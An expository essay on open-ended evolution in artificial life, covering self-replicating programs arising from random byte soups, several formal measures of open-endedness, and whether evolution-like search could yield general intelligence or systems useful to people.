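Tierra, Avida and Chromaria all start from an ancestor that can already reproduce. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random programs instead. Its main experiment filled a "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. In each interaction, the system joins two strings end to end, runs the result as a program for a limited number of steps, and splits it back into two strings. The programming language has only ten instructions, which move two pointers, change or copy a byte, and repeat a section of code. Because the program and its data are the same string, a program can overwrite itself or its partner.

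Most early interactions do little. Eventually some string contains a loop that copies itself over whatever it meets. The overwritten string does the same in its next interaction, and copies soon fill the soup. In about 40% of runs, this change came within 16,000 rounds, with each string interacting about once per round. Most runs included random mutations, but replicators also arose without them, because programs create variation by rewriting each other. More complex dynamics followed the takeover.

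The result shows that self-replicating programs can arise without anyone writing one or scoring programs for fitness. It is less clear how much the interactions contributed. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), John Koza had already found self-replicating Lisp programs by random search, and *BFF* (2026), a later study of the byte soup, credits a colleague with pointing out how quickly they can be found at random. The programming language also matters. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw no replicators arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, although they could write one by hand. The language in which replicators did arise has a copy instruction, which provides much of what self-replication requires.

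### Measuring whether a run is open-ended

Mark Bedau's activity statistics, introduced in 1992, measure whether new types of creature keep appearing and lasting. In a simple version, a type's activity is the number of rounds it has existed. Three types that have lasted 2, 5 and 8 rounds have a mean activity of 5. Long survival could be luck, so researchers also run a neutral "shadow" of the world with the same number of births and deaths, in which chance decides which creatures reproduce and die. If no type lasts more than three rounds in the shadow, types that last longer than that in the real run have probably been useful. Evolution counts as unbounded if new types keep passing that threshold and activity keeps growing.

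*Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* reports that adaptive success grew at first and then quickly levelled off in Evita, a world like Tierra, and in Bugs, a world of simulated animals. Tierra gave similar results. Alastair Channon's world Geb reached the highest grade on such statistics, which can show that types persist for a reason but not that they are interesting. Stanley and colleagues note that anyone watching Geb could see creatures learning to chase each other and little else of interest.

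Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, build an observer into the definition. A system produces a series of artifacts, which could be creatures, aircraft designs or research papers. The observer has seen the first t of them and predicts artifact T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the prediction error and E its average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold:

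- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Suppose each new machine in a series keeps all the parts of the last one and adds a part of a new kind. The observer's error on a machine is the number of its parts that the observer has never seen.

| Machines seen so far | Error on machine 4 | Error on machine 5 | Error on machine 6 |
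|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Errors grow along each row, so there is always something less familiar ahead, and they shrink down each column, so studying earlier machines helps predict later ones. A television showing static fails the novelty condition, because once the observer has learned how often each pixel lights up, there is nothing left to learn. If the television switches to an unrelated kind of static at every press of a button, it fails the learnability condition instead, because watching earlier channels doesn't help predict the next one.

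The strict definition is fragile. If the third machine were an exact copy of the second, seeing it would teach the observer nothing and learnability would fail. Hughes and colleagues suggest a looser version that allows a small probability of exceptions. They also count a system as open-ended if it is so only for a limited time. For example, DeepMind's AdA, an agent that learned games in a huge generated world, began to level off after about a month of training.

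*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* objects that an agent can keep producing novel, learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. It proposes to ask how much an agent has to know to do as well as it does. In the simplest setting, an agent repeatedly chooses an action A, and the reward depends on unknown facts about the world, θ. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs in order to choose actions that earn ρ on average:

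B_ρ = min I(θ; A), over all ways of choosing A with an average reward of at least ρ

Here I is mutual information, the quantity used to define empowerment, and "min" stands for the greatest lower bound. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make its average bit-equivalent grow in proportion to time.

With eight slot machines, identifying the best one takes 3 bits, so the bit-equivalent can never exceed 3, however long the agent plays. Infinitely many machines with independent payouts don't solve this, because the bit-equivalent then grows no faster than the logarithm of time. The paper's open-ended example amounts to an endless row of switches. Each switch has a hidden value drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the agent earns the total value of the switches it turns on, plus noise. About one switch in six is worth turning on. An agent that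 knew a switch's value exactly would gain about 0.08 from it on average, so it has to keep learning about new switches to keep earning more. A variant where the reward is always 0 or 1 is also open-ended, so the reward need not grow without limit.

### Whether the observer has to be human

Hughes and colleagues regard people as the most important observers, because they want systems that make things of value to people. But they allow any observer, so that their definition of open-endedness also covers natural evolution, which produced novelty long before anyone was watching. Whether a system counts as open-ended therefore depends on the observer. No new version of DeepMind's Go-playing program would surprise somebody who already knew the perfect strategy for Go. An expert would find the versions surprising and instructive, while an average player would at some point stop learning from them.

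Hughes and colleagues leave open whether all sensible observers could agree about which systems are open-ended, but they describe one way it might happen. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have generated the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Observers whose predictions all approached this ideal would eventually agree about which systems are predictable, and so about which are open-ended.

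Such agreement would settle how well an observer predicts, but not which errors matter. Hughes and colleagues use the choice of ℓ to represent what is interesting. An observer of Tierra could count errors in predicting each creature's exact instructions, or only errors in predicting its way of life. If it counted errors in the instructions, meaningless mutations might make the run look new long after the creatures' ways of life had become predictable. The other two measures also depend on people's choices, even if a machine does the observing. With activity statistics, somebody has to decide whether to track genes, whole programs or size classes. The bit-equivalent needs no observer, but it does need a reward and the designer's initial beliefs about θ.

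### Endless novelty

Even with the right measure, an evolution-like criterion might not yield endless novelty, might yield novelty without general intelligence, or might yield intelligence of no use to anyone. The evidence differs for each of these possible failures.

Life on Earth has produced new forms for billions of years, and no designed criterion has done anything comparable. But digital worlds without imposed tasks have repeatedly stagnated. Standish reports the common explanation that their organisms quickly exhaust the possibilities of a simple environment. Ray tried to remedy this by releasing Tierra onto a network of computers to provide a richer environment. His team evolved multicellular programs that persisted, but according to Standish, their complexity did not grow.

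Defenders of the survival criterion can reply that nobody has run the experiment at close to the right scale. The memory in Ray's system held a few hundred creatures. Miikkulainen (2026), in *Open-ended Neuroevolution*, points out that biology works with huge populations, weak selection and many neutral mutations, whereas engineers select strongly and stop early. Mass extinctions may also help. In experiments by Lehman and Miikkulainen, wiping out most of a population favoured lineages whose offspring varied more, because those lineages refilled the empty niches fastest. Simulated walkers also found more kinds of behaviour after each extinction.

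But scale may not be enough. Miikkulainen notes that no computational system has yet produced a major transition, in which individuals give up reproducing independently and form a larger whole, as when single cells became bodies. The stagnation of small worlds is strong evidence that survival is not sufficient in every world, but weak evidence about very large ones. Endless novelty might also be dull. Stanley and colleagues imagine running a system of co-evolving mazes and robots for a billion years and finding mazes the size of the solar system. They are not sure this would count as open-endedness in the fullest sense.

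### General intelligence

Clune's case for AI-generating algorithms rests partly on evolution having produced intelligence once. That single success is weak evidence of how likely intelligence is to emerge again, because any species able to ask the question will find intelligence in its own past. Whether intelligence evolves on half of all habitable planets or on one in a billion billion, a large enough universe will contain observers, and all of them will look back on a history that led to them. Standish notes that this selection effect applies to life on Earth but not to digital worlds, which people can watch whether or not anything interesting evolves. He also cites work on the timing of evolution's major steps as a sign that the outcome was extremely rare.

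Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), give the best reply to the selection-effect objection. The selection effect explains why our own ancestors became intelligent, but it does not require octopuses or crows to solve problems too. These animals evolved complex behaviour on separate branches from ours, so the abilities they share with us were probably not a fluke. This is weaker evidence about language and science, which evolved only once, and no evidence about the steps before those branches separated.

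Computation is another obstacle. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimated that reproducing evolution's search would take about 10⁴¹ arithmetic operations, or a few times 10²⁴ operations per second for a billion years. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would be a hundred trillion times smaller. The estimate could be far too high if, as Clune hopes, a designed search can skip much of that computation. It could also be too low, because it includes the computation done by nervous systems but not the cost of simulating the bodies, weather and other organisms that selected them.

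A simulation's physics affects how much of the surroundings it must include. Ray argued that instructions like Tierra's can express any computation, so evolving programs should be able to reach any level of complexity. But this generality does not make a mind easy to find, as with Clune's encodings for environments, and SUBLEQ is equally general yet hinders even the first step. Earth's chemistry offers light to see by and muscles to move with, while Tierra's programs have nothing to perceive except other programs. A defender can answer that chemistry was not designed to produce minds either, so a rich world might produce them without its designer knowing how. But people know of only one physics that has produced minds, and they know of it only because it produced people.

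Selection by survival may help systems cope with events that nobody could have foreseen or given a probability. *Evolution and the Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine learning neglects such events. Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward in situations like those it trained on. Evolution produces many different lineages, and only those that cope with each new surprise remain, so some species thrive on continents their ancestors never saw. The paper contrasts human drivers, who manage abroad on the other side of the road, with self-driving cars, for which the same switch without retraining would be very ambitious.

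Invasive species are evolution's successes, though, and most species that ever lived are extinct. Evolution's robustness belongs to the whole population and comes with enormous losses, which a company with one fleet of cars could hardly accept. A critic could also say that training on more varied data leaves fewer surprises.

### Rewards that evolution might choose

An individual can learn from a signal other than fitness. Animals seek food, warmth and play, but few seem to seek descendants. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto (2009) treated finding such a signal as a search problem. For each candidate reward, agents live out lifetimes in worlds drawn from some distribution, learning from that reward alone. The program scores each lifetime with a fitness function and keeps the reward whose agents do best on average. Reward designers search in the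 same way, but they score agents by their own criteria instead of lifetime fitness.

In one experiment, an agent lived on a small grid with two boxes, and its fitness was the amount of food it ate. In one version, the boxes held no food during the first half of its life. The best reward function the search found rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. Through what looked like idle play, the agent learned to open the boxes before food arrived. A reward for eating alone would have given it no reason to practise. Curiosity could have evolved in a similar way, as a drive that helped survival without having survival as its goal.

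The experiment supports the idea that selecting for fitness can produce useful intrinsic motivation, but only within limits. The researchers defined the fitness function, the worlds and the range of rewards to try. The evolved reward is also tuned to the worlds in which it was selected, so the agent would still be rewarded for opening the boxes even if food never appeared in them again.

### Things that people want

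An evolved creature can succeed without being useful to people. Tierra's parasites, for example, did very well by their own standard but did no work for anyone. Ray acknowledges this by quoting the theorist Peter Cariani, who warned that devices that set their own criteria would not serve our purposes, since those criteria might well diverge from ours. Rafiee and Sutton also discuss self-set criteria. They draw on a view of living things in which an organism's standards of success come from its need to keep itself going, and are its own because nobody imposed them.

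Avida's experimenters got logical operations by rewarding organisms that performed them, much as breeders have long selected crops and dogs for the traits they want. Nature has also produced many things people value, such as penicillin and wood, without anyone selecting for them, but people had to find these among a great many organisms that were of no use to them. Hughes and colleagues expect the same difficulty with artificial systems, which could end up producing obscure theorems or useless proteins unless somebody steers them. They say that steering a system without ending its open-endedness is an unsolved problem.

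Stanley and colleagues suggest steering evolution through the environment. They think it may be easier to work out which surroundings would encourage good values to evolve than to define those values mathematically, and they imagine an artificial world in which gentle cooperation flourishes. Human values arose through evolution, which counts in favour of the idea, but cruelty also evolved under the same physics. In Tierra, cheaters soon evolved and lived between the cooperators.
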